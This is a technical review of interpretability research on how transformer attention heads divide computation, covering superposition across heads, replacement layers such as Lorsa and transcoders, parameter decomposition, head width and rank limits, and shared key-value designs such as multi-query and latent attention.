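Anthropic calls these rules OV-incoherent. A single head can't implement two of them without errors like "keep … in bay", because its OV circuit receives information only about A (here, "keep"). A layer with more rules than heads therefore seems to have too few heads. The trained models handled this by encoding each rule across at least two heads.

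Two months later, the team found that the shortage was not real. Two heads can implement a large number of these rules without error, using the shared-features solution described earlier. One head predicts the completion from B alone, and the other cancels that prediction when A is absent. If f(B) is what the first head writes at token B, then

layer output = f(B) − f(B) × [A is absent] = f(B) × [A is present],

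where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Ten rules therefore reduce to two operations, looking up a completion and checking for A, and two heads are enough for two operations. This is composition, in which simple operations combine into a more complex one.

A later toy task, OV-coherent, was meant to require several heads to share a computation. Each text contains two signal tokens, numbers from 1 to 4, and at a final 0 the model has to name the pair. There are ten possible pairs, since order doesn't matter and a number can occur twice. In models with two heads that solved the task, one head prioritised 2, then 3, 4 and 1, and the other used the reverse order, so together they always covered both tokens. Each head raised the logits of several pairs consistent with the token it found, and the correct pair received the largest total.

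However, one head of width 4 can also do this. Suppose the head divides its attention equally between the two signal tokens, so that it averages the points they contribute. For each number, its OV circuit gives 3 points to the pair in which that number occurs twice and 2 points to every other pair that contains it. If the text contains 3 and 4, the pair (3, 4) scores 2, the pairs (3, 3) and (4, 4) score 1.5, and no other pair scores more than 1. If the text contains 3 twice, (3, 3) scores 3 and the next-highest pairs score 2. The trained models split the computation across heads even though this simpler solution existed, so such a split doesn't prove that a layer has run out of heads.

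Both tasks show that the number of rules does not reliably indicate the number of computations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the term "attention head superposition" only when a layer implements more computations than the heads it spreads them across. A layer can spread a computation over several heads without meeting that condition.

The clearest toy example that meets this criterion is the model from Anthropic's January 2024 update, which compressed five known heads into two. But the experiment gave the model the five attention patterns and let it mix them linearly. A real head computes its pattern with a softmax, whose weights must be positive and add up to 1, so it can't mix patterns as freely.

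### The task fixes only the total

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines a case that should favour one head per computation. Its transformers learn sequences generated by several hidden factors that change independently, and each factor has its own subspace in the residual stream, perpendicular to the others. The exact update the model should make for each factor is known in advance from theory.

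*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that some heads specialised in one factor, some jointly updated a single factor, and others contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the statistics of the process, the number of heads and the course of training.

The reason is that the task constrains only the heads' total contribution to each factor. As an illustration, suppose a layer has to update two factors, A and B, from the two preceding tokens. The update for A needs 0.5 times the previous token's value and 0.25 times the value before that. For B, the multipliers are 0.2 and 0.6. Two heads could do this in either of these ways:

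| Arrangement | Head | Attention to previous token | Attention to the token before that | Strength of writing to A | Strength of writing to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Specialised | 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shared | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Multiplying each head's attention by its writing strength and adding the results for the two heads gives the same four numbers in both arrangements. But in the shared arrangement, neither head's attention pattern resembles the pattern required for A or B. The study therefore proposes effective subspace attention, a measure that combines attention patterns with OV routing to recover what reaches each subspace.

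The two arrangements also differ in rank, because each specialised head writes along one direction and each shared head writes along both. The attention output has rank 2 in either case, but in the shared arrangement Z has rank 4 and the output matrix merges four signals into two directions. Heads can therefore overlap in what they write even when the computations they carry out are independent and use perpendicular subspaces.

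Indirect evidence suggests that the division of work among heads can also vary in language models. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares models trained from different random starting points. Heads in the middle layers differed most between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. Weight decay made the heads more consistent. However, the runs may have learned somewhat different computations instead of dividing the same ones differently.

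### Tying each feature to one head

Jermyn and colleagues tested for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Their main tool, the multitoken transcoder, approximates an attention layer with 100,000 features. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present at each token.
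2. Each feature moves between tokens according to its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The weights can be negative.
3. A decoder adds one fixed direction per feature to the output at the destination token.

The team then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, because they more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The team took these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

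Features tied to one head must do worse because they can't combine heads that attend differently. If two heads had the same attention pattern, a feature tied to one of them could cover both by writing more strongly. But some of these combinations may exist only in the transcoder, since a feature that can mix patterns freely has more ways to fit the data, whether or not the model contains a matching computation. For example, many features attended to the current token with a positive weight and to the previous token with a negative one, and the team doesn't know what this is for.

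In another experiment, the researchers looked for representations that span layers. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. One covered layer 4, one covered layer 10, and one covered both. At equal error, the joint autoencoder used about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

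We would expect a saving of one half if nearly every active feature appeared in both layers. As with predictable keys, a common input could produce this overlap without the heads cooperating, because much of what the residual stream contains at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10.

The transcoders also provided the evidence for the continuum mentioned earlier, between attention behaviours that need few OV dimensions and those that need many. Features with similar mixtures of heads share an attention pattern but carry different information, so a group of them could be a single behaviour with many OV dimensions. The group sizes followed a smooth power law rather than splitting into small and large, regardless of how many groups the clustering method was set to find. The two-layer autoencoder gave nearly the same result.

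All these methods take the original heads' attention patterns as given or ignore them. The team had first trained a wide attention layer to imitate the original, with a separate head for each feature, so that every feature had to form its own attention pattern. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team stopped because the layer was too difficult to train.

### Thousands of one-dimensional heads

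He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement layer of this general kind on Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small units. Each unit reads one direction at the tokens it attends to and writes one direction at the current token. Its strength at position i is

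zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the unit's attention from i to j, and vⱼ is the single number it reads at j. Only the strongest units at each token contribute to the output.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Units active per token | Independent sets of query and key weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

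The units' queries and keys are as wide as the original heads', not one-dimensional, and groups of units share them to save computation. In Pythia-160M, narrowing the queries and keys greatly reduced accuracy. Accuracy also fell sharply when the layer had fewer independent sets of query and key weights than original heads. This is evidence against widespread duplication of attention patterns, since a layer with several duplicates should have needed fewer sets.

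Many units are finer versions of known heads. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". It draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, both induction heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, several units can divide a single piece of information. Given "36 + 62 =", three units carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

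In the main text, He and colleagues report that about 25% of the units are spread across several original heads, which would leave most concentrated in one. They give a higher figure in an appendix. For each unit in Pythia-160M, they estimated how much each original head contributes and counted the smallest number of heads that together supply more than 90%.

| Original heads needed | Approximate share of units |
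|---|---|
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

By this count, half the units are spread over several heads. The main text's figure of 25% matches only the units that need at least three heads. The result also depends on the threshold, because a unit that gets 88% of its output from one head still counts as spread. He and colleagues found no clear trend across layers.

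### Shared attention, separate information

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, decomposed a model's own weights instead of training a replacement for its attention layers. Their language model has 67 million parameters and four layers. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

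Each component reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. Training imposes three main requirements:

- The components, together with a remainder term, must add up to the original weights.
- As few components as possible should matter at any given token.
- Removing any combination of the components that don't matter should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

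The query matrix contains the weights of every head in the layer, so a query component can lie in one head or extend across all of them. The analysis focused on layer 1, which has six heads. VPD found that this layer uses 15 query components, 48 key components, 226 value components and 97 output components. If the decomposition is accurate, the queries of all six heads depend on at most 15 directions in the residual stream. The values depend on many more, which fits the earlier evidence that heads share more in their keys and queries than in their values.

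#### Attending to the previous token

Head 1 is the layer's clearest previous-token head, but other heads also attend to recent tokens. Most of this attention comes from query component 316 and key component 329, which matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both components have their largest weights in head 1 but also have substantial weights in other heads.

A pair of components that is active almost everywhere can still pick out the previous token, thanks to rotary position encoding. The pair's contribution to the attention score in head h is

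contribution = a × b × (u_q · R u_k).

Here a and b are the strengths of the query and key components at the two tokens, u_q and u_k are the parts of those components that belong to head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. If u_q and u_k start 30 degrees apart, and each token of distance turns one relative to the other by 30 degrees, they line up at a distance of one token and are at right angles at a distance of four. The contribution is largest for the previous token, whatever the two tokens are. Real heads add up many such rotations at different speeds.

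Ablation supports this account. Removing query component 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component had no visible effect on this attention. Cancelling only the interaction between components 316 and 329 also eliminated it.

Work on GPT-2 also suggests that attending to the previous token is a simple operation. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used singular value decomposition to split heads' query-key matrices into perpendicular components. A previous-token head relied mainly on one component, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, presumably because it has to compare tokens in full. Such simple operations can also appear in more than one head. In *Beyond Components* (2025), the strongest singular direction of one head marks the first token of a sequence,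 and a head in another layer has a direction with the same function.

#### What the heads move

Bushnaq and colleagues then compared how the heads in layer 1 process the tokens they attend to. They left out head 4, which takes little part in previous-token attention. They measured how similar the other heads' OV circuits are in the directions they read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which real activations vary. The baseline was the similarity between random matrices weighted in the same way.

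Both kinds of overlap were close to chance, which the team considers only weak evidence for distinct subspaces. Still, the heads clearly share a mechanism for selecting which token to attend to, and they seem to move mostly different information from that token. The team suggests the reason may be that a single head can read only as many dimensions as its width allows, so several heads together can carry more information about the previous token.

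This sharing does little to explain low-rank attention outputs, and neither does the overlap between queries and keys in other models. If the heads' output subspaces overlapped no more than expected by chance, the overlap would reduce the layer's rank no more than it would with a random output matrix.

#### Computations that are shared unevenly

Query component 316 also pairs with key component 119 to make heads attend to earlier punctuation, line breaks and common linking words such as "and". Key component 119 matters at only 16% of tokens. Almost every head uses this pair, but over different distances. Head 4 can attend to such tokens many positions back, while head 2 attends weakly and only to very recent ones. In this case, the heads' output subspaces were somewhat more similar than expected by chance, so what they write may overlap a little.

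This example fits both parts of the hypothesis. Head 1 attends to both previous tokens and boundaries, and each of these behaviours involves several heads.

Other computations are more localised. Query component 308 is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mostly when an earlier word is "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is" or "there seems". Two key components detect these earlier words. Almost all the weight of component 308 is in head 3, with some in head 5, and its effect in other heads is negligible. These heads then move information using value components that aren't confined to particular heads.

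### Do the methods create the spreading?

These methods favour compact descriptions, which can merge things that are separate in the model. Suppose two heads tend to write in the same direction at the same tokens, but for unrelated reasons. Lorsa allows only a fixed number of active units per token, so it can free one up by representing both heads with a single unit. That unit would then appear to be spread over two heads.

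Parameter decomposition carries a similar risk. If several heads read the same direction of the residual stream at almost every token, one query component can cover them all more efficiently than a separate component for each. Removing query component 316 shows that these heads depend on a common direction, but they might still work independently if each had its own copy of that input.

In at least one clear case, a method produced structure that explains nothing. In a separate experiment, Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain attention patterns with features that several heads could share. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit. When the features could have positive or negative weights in each head, the rest tended to cancel out, with half raising attention scores and half lowering them. Adding more features did not improve the fit.

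#### Controls on the dictionaries

He and colleagues checked whether Lorsa merely copies the original heads' attention patterns by training it from three starting points:

| Lorsa's query and key weights | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and kept fixed | 12.4% |

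They conclude that training finds information that the original query and key weights lack. But the gain is only about one percentage point, and a pattern can improve the fit even if the model doesn't use it. A more useful comparison would be to count the units spread over several heads when the weights are fixed. If there were far fewer, much of the spreading would come from Lorsa's freedom to form new patterns.

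Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD splits one mechanism into many narrow ones. They varied the number of available components from half to four times the number in their main experiment. The number used across the whole model stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active features in two kinds of transcoder grew almost in line with the number available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split mechanisms artificially. But a stable count doesn't rule out the opposite error, in which VPD merges mechanisms that belong to separate heads and so makes one computation appear to be spread over them.

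#### Changing the original heads

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, intervened in the original heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first calculated how much each head contributes to the connection between two features. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the total is

connection = Σₕ aₛ aₜ × (vₜ · OₕVₕvₛ) × attentionₕ,

where aₛ and aₜ are the features' strengths, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, OₕVₕ is the OV circuit of head h, and attentionₕ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's.

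In one test, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that contributed most to this copying. They removed a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle from the word "Sally", but only in those heads' QK circuits. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

To get this effect, they had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop doing so. Much of the apparent spreading was therefore probably backup, but the copying still depended on several heads. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features but did not replace the heads, so a replacement layer can't have caused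 this result.

The heads also attended to the same word based on more than one match. When the prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended with "Aunt Mary", one match was that "Sue" had followed "Mary", and another was that "Sue" was part of the name of an aunt or uncle. The two matches contributed to the attention score largely independently. Attention to a word can therefore depend on several computations even within one head.

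The factored-process transformers would test the dictionary methods more strictly, because researchers know the correct computation in those models and can inspect the heads to see whether they share it. Applying Lorsa and VPD to models with specialised heads would show how often each method wrongly spreads one computation over several heads.

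## What happens when heads are made narrower, fewer or partly shared?

Researchers use replacement layers and weight decompositions to describe the division of labour in a trained model. They can also train a new model with a different number of heads per layer, or with heads that are narrower or share different parts, to see which arrangements work. However, a model that works with fewer separate parts may divide the labour differently from the model it is compared with.

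### More heads or wider heads

If the number of weights in a layer is fixed, adding heads makes each head narrower. If each head had its own keys and values, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B's size could have 32 heads of width 128, 64 of width 64 or 16 of width 256. The layer's output could have rank 4,096 in each case. The choice affects how many attention patterns the layer can compute and how many numbers each head can use to compare two tokens.

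Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) argued in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head can be too narrow to produce some attention patterns. For a text of n tokens, a head multiplies its queries by its keys to get an n-by-n table of scores, so the table's rank is at most the head width. They proved that if the width is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent, a head can produce any pattern of positive attention weights, given the right query and key matrices. Narrower heads can't produce every such pattern. This limit applies to a single head's attention weights, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the rank of a whole layer's output.

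Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared versions of BERT-large with 8 heads of width 128, 16 of width 64 and 32 of width 32. All had 336 million parameters. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the F1 score fell from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. Most of the pre-training used texts of 128 tokens, so only the eight-head version met the theorem's condition. When they set the head width independently of the number of heads, a model with a residual stream of 512 dimensions matched BERT-large, which has 1,024.

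The drop in F1 is small, though, and the theorem's condition seems stricter than language requires. Llama-3.1-8B processes texts of many thousands of tokens with heads of width 128. A head rarely needs to produce an arbitrary attention pattern, and a width of about log n is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each token attends to only a few others.

### A task that narrow heads do badly

That last result comes from earlier work cited by Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, who asked whether many narrow heads can replace one wide head. They published the work at ICLR 2025 as *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*. Their task is to find which of several vectors x is nearest to a given vector y. For vectors of length 1,

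squared distance = 2 − 2(x · y),

so the nearest vector is the one with the largest dot product. A single head as wide as the vectors can compute these dot products directly and solve the task for any number of candidates.

A head of width r computes its scores from only r numbers per candidate, although every direction matters equally for the distance. Suppose there are two candidates at right angles in d dimensions. Amsel and colleagues proved that one layer of such heads has a mean squared error of at least ε unless the number of heads exceeds roughly

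(d/r)^(1/ε).

Halving the permitted error therefore squares the number of heads needed, if we ignore the constants. The bound holds even if each head can use any rule to turn its r numbers into attention weights and has a full-rank OV circuit.

Experiments on a similar task, finding the farthest of 16 vectors in 64 dimensions, showed the same pattern. A one-layer transformer learned the task with a single head of width 64 but failed with 128 heads of width 32, which have 64 times the total width. Extra layers helped, but narrow heads still did clearly worse.

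Amsel and colleagues also describe a two-layer solution that uses only heads of width 1. When there are two candidates, a random such head picks the right one slightly more than half the time. The first layer collects the votes of many heads, and the second finds the majority. In this extreme case of a computation spread over heads, no head has a recognisable role and removing one hardly matters, though each compares the candidates along a different direction. The construction needs extra input dimensions to keep count, and they conjecture that no narrow-headed transformer of fixed size can handle every number of candidates.

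*Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, the slides for a talk, reports results from rerunning the code of an earlier study of in-context learning with head widths from 48 down to 3. The number of parameters stayed the same, and the models with more, narrower heads did worse. The slides do not claim that narrow heads are a mistake for most practical problems.

### A task that rewards splitting

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion on a different task. The layer must store a list of relations in its weights, such as a fixed successor for each token in a vocabulary, and attend to the successor whenever it appears in the text. Adler studies how many relations the layer can store.

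A counting argument gives a lower limit on the total key width, which is the number of heads times the head width. Each unit of total width adds one column to the query matrices and one to the key matrices, for a total of 1,536 weights in a model with 768 dimensions. Storing a successor for each of 6,144 tokens takes about 68,000 bits. If each weight stored one bit, the layer would need a total key width of at least 45, however that width is divided among heads.

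The division matters because of interference, as in superposition. With more tokens than dimensions, a head looking for one token also responds weakly to others. In Adler's construction, a head that handles B tokens has

signal ∝ width, interference ∝ (B / d_model) × √width.

The signal must exceed the interference, so the necessary width grows with B². If two heads each take half the tokens, each needs only a quarter of the original width, which halves the total. Further splits keep reducing the total until the heads are too narrow to tell tokens apart reliably. The minimum width grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or with the square of that logarithm when the head uses softmax.

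In experiments on a simplified layer without softmax or values, the smallest sufficient total width grew roughly in proportion to m log m / d_model for a vocabulary of m tokens, as predicted. Heads at that threshold had widths between 5 and 24.

Adler then trained a full transformer layer on the 6,144 most common tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text, using GPT-2's fixed token vectors. Each of 16 positions held the sum of two token vectors. Given a token, the layer had to recall its successor, find the pair that contained the successor, and output the other member of the pair. Everything it needed was at one position, so it never had to attend to two positions at once.

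Models with several heads beat single-head models at every total width tested, from 64 to 512. At the larger widths, some single-head runs failed completely and the rest stalled at about 81% accuracy. Four or eight heads usually worked best, but eight heads were too many at a total width of 64, where each head had only 8 dimensions.

Some of this advantage may come from easier training, because a lack of capacity wouldn't explain why a wider single head sometimes fails completely. Adler's quadratic requirement for a single head applies only within his construction, so a better single-head design might exist. But a wider head can't always replace a second one. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (2026) reports that training reliably produced one-head solutions to a task on directed graphs without cycles, while graphs with cycles required two heads.

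In Amsel and colleagues' task, a head compares vectors that can point anywhere, so discarding any direction loses information. The other task is easier because the head compares items from a fixed vocabulary, and a short code is enough to distinguish them. Language models probably face both kinds of problem, and neither result gives the best head width for them.

Adler's construction also suggests that heads can divide labour in a way the usual labels don't capture. All its heads look up stored relations, but they do so for different tokens. Removing one would destroy a particular set of relations, even though the heads would seem redundant if their roles were described only in general terms.

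### How heads come to differ during training

The results above concern what heads can do. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study what training produces, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each text consists of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal. The signal is a weighted sum of F hidden directions, which are the same in every text, with weights that vary between texts. The attention layer must return the vector that contains the signal. Each of its H heads scores every position by its dot product with a single learned vector, then applies softmax to the scores. The layer averages the heads' outputs.

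When the vectors have many dimensions, the whole course of training depends on a few numbers, chiefly how well each head aligns with each hidden direction. If the signal has a non-zero average, all the heads first turn towards that average together. They separate later, as small differences left over from the random starting weights grow exponentially. In D dimensions these differences start at a size of about 1/√D, so they become visible after

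time ≈ log(√D) / c,

where c is the growth rate. The rate is highest along the hidden direction in which the signal varies most, so the heads separate along that direction first and then along weaker ones. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the heads found the average after about 1 unit of time and began to separate after about 10.

With two hidden directions and four softmax heads, each head learns a different combination of signs (plus-plus, plus-minus, minus-plus or minus-minus), so every head responds to both directions. Sagitova and colleagues also tried a version of softmax that normalises over all the heads together, and heads using it tended to learn single directions. Whether heads specialise can therefore depend on the normalisation as well as on the task.

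#### Why about H minus F heads can go

The researchers trained eight heads on signals with four hidden directions, then removed heads one at a time and rescaled the output. They could remove about four heads before the error rose much. In general, with H heads and F hidden directions, they could remove about H − F. The signal always lies within the F directions, so about one head per direction is enough to detect it, and the remaining heads mostly respond to signals that other heads already detect.

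This experimental result holds only approximately. For the modified softmax, though, F heads provably reach the lowest possible error when each text uses just one of the F directions. If the weights vary continuously, a few more heads still help.

Softmax heads can each hold a different mixture of the same features, so the four removable heads need not be copies of the four that remain. When the researchers removed more than H − F heads, the error rose more gently for ordinary softmax than for the versions with more specialised heads. A gradual decline in performance after pruning may therefore indicate that heads share features.

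Unneeded heads also do some harm in this model, because a softmax head that matches nothing in the text must still attend somewhere, which adds noise to the average. Real models can reduce this noise with attention sinks and with their value and output matrices. The solvable model has no value or output matrices, so every head passes on whole token vectors, and the model can't show whether trained heads write in overlapping directions.

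### Sharing keys and values

Some architectures keep the number of heads but make them share projections. In multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, all the heads in a layer use one set of keys and values. This is the extreme case of the grouped-query attention used in Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) trained models with different kinds of sharing on the same educational web text. They also trained models with their own method, LRKV, and with DeepSeek's latent attention. The table gives the size of the key-value cache, the loss on new text, and the share of HumanEval's code-writing problems solved after further training.

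| Attention | Cache size, 2.5B model | Loss, 2.5B | Loss, 6.3B | HumanEval, 2.5B | HumanEval, 6.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | 100% | 2.389 | 2.319 | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Grouped-query | 33% | 2.397 | 2.354 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Multi-query | 6% | 2.408 | 2.304 | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Latent | 8% | 2.392 | 2.377 | 12.8% | 13.4% |
| LRKV | 48% | 2.376 | 2.288 | 11.7% | 12.8% |

Loss doesn't rise steadily as heads share more. In the larger model, multi-query attention has a lower loss than both grouped-query attention, which shares less, and attention with separate keys and values for each head. These differences are small and may depend partly on the details of training. The drop in code-writing performance is much larger and appears at both model sizes, so complete sharing seems to remove something that has little effect on average loss.

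Low loss under sharing shows that a model can learn to predict text without separate key and value projections, but not that the heads of an ordinary model do the same work. Heads that share keys can still use different queries and attend to different tokens. A model trained with sharing can also adapt to it from the start, unlike the already trained models that lost accuracy when half their heads' keys and values were rebuilt.

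#### DeepSeek's latent attention

Multi-head latent attention makes the heads share a compressed input. McCormick's *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* gives the dimensions for DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model with 128 heads of width 128 in each layer. The layer compresses the 7,168 numbers in the residual stream to a latent vector of 512, from which each head computes a key and a value using its own matrices. The queries come from a second latent vector of 1,536 numbers. Apart from a small extra key for position, the model needs to store only the 512 numbers for each token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for separate keys and values.

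This design forces the heads to read from overlapping directions. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces share the equivalent of about 2 directions in a space of 7,168 dimensions, but 32 in a space of 512. The heads can still do different work because each has its own matrices for using the shared information.

The heads' outputs must also overlap, because together they have 128 × 128 = 16,384 dimensions and the residual stream has only 7,168. However specialised the heads are, at least 9,216 dimensions must be lost to overlap or left unused.

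McCormick also counted the directions each layer's output matrix needs to keep 99.9% of the sum of its squared singular values. The matrices in the first 10 to 15 layers needed relatively few, but in about 80% of the layers there was little unused rank. DeepSeek-V3's heads therefore read from a narrow common space but can write to most of the residual stream.

When he analysed individual heads in layer 13, he found that their output matrices had consistently high rank, but many of their value matrices did not. About 16 of the 128 heads could have lost half their dimensions with little effect on the product of their value and output matrices. In layer 25, both kinds of matrix were close to full rank for every head. So some heads in the earlier layers have narrow weights, but this is not typical. Activations could still be narrower than these weights allow.

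### Shared keys with head-specific corrections

LRKV lies between complete sharing and full separation. It writes the key matrix of each head h as

Wₕ = W_shared + UₕBₕᵀ,

where the second term is a correction of rank r that belongs to that head alone. Value matrices have the same form. With r = 0, this is multi-query attention. The 2.5-billion-parameter model has 18 heads of width 128, and with r = 55 its cache is

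1/18 + 55/128 ≈ 48.5%

of the usual size. O'Neill and colleagues found that corrections of about 36% to 43% of the head width were enough to beat separate keys and values on loss.

This could suggest that more than half of each head's key and value matrices is redundant, but another of their experiments complicates that reading. They trained small models of about 128 million parameters, with heads of width 128, and varied r:

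| Key and value matrices | Loss |
|---|---|
| Fully shared (multi-query) | 2.929 |
| Shared, with corrections of rank 8 | 2.908 |
| Separate | 2.903 |
| Shared, with corrections of rank 46 | 2.893 |
| Shared, with corrections of rank 128 | 2.877 |

A correction of rank 128 can turn the shared matrix into any other matrix of the same size. The model in the last row can therefore represent the same heads as the model with separate matrices, yet it has a lower loss. Its advantage must come from how it trains rather than what its heads can express. Some of the benefit at lower ranks may have the same cause, in which case it is little evidence of whether ordinary heads are redundant.

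#### What varies among the heads?

O'Neill and colleagues also measured how much the heads in a layer differ. They multiplied each head's query and key matrices to get its QK circuit as a single matrix, and treated the 18 heads' matrices as points in a high-dimensional space. They then subtracted the average point and used principal component analysis to count the directions needed to cover 90% of the variation. Models with separate keys and values needed 16 to 17 directions, as did LRKV.

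Subtracting the average across the 18 heads leaves at most 17 directions. If the variation were spread evenly over those 17, covering 90% of it would take 16, so the result is about as high as this measure can go. Nine pairs of identical heads would leave at most eight directions, so the result is strong evidence against wholesale duplication of QK circuits.

It is weaker evidence for specialisation, because each of these matrices has more than five million entries, and unrelated matrices of that size are almost always nearly perpendicular. Heads with random weights would score just as high without having any useful role.

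The result is also compatible with highly predictable keys. In the multi-query models, all the heads share the same keys, yet the heads still needed 14 to 15 directions. The QK circuit combines keys with queries, so a difference in either is enough to separate two heads. For example, if two heads have identical keys but one attends to names and the other to verbs, their QK circuits can be perpendicular.

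O'Neill and colleagues suggest that heads in multi-query models compensate for their shared keys by making their queries more diverse. The results fit this explanation, but testing it would require comparing only the queries with those of ordinary models. The count also leaves out the OV circuits, so two heads could differ completely on this measure and still write the same information in the same directions.
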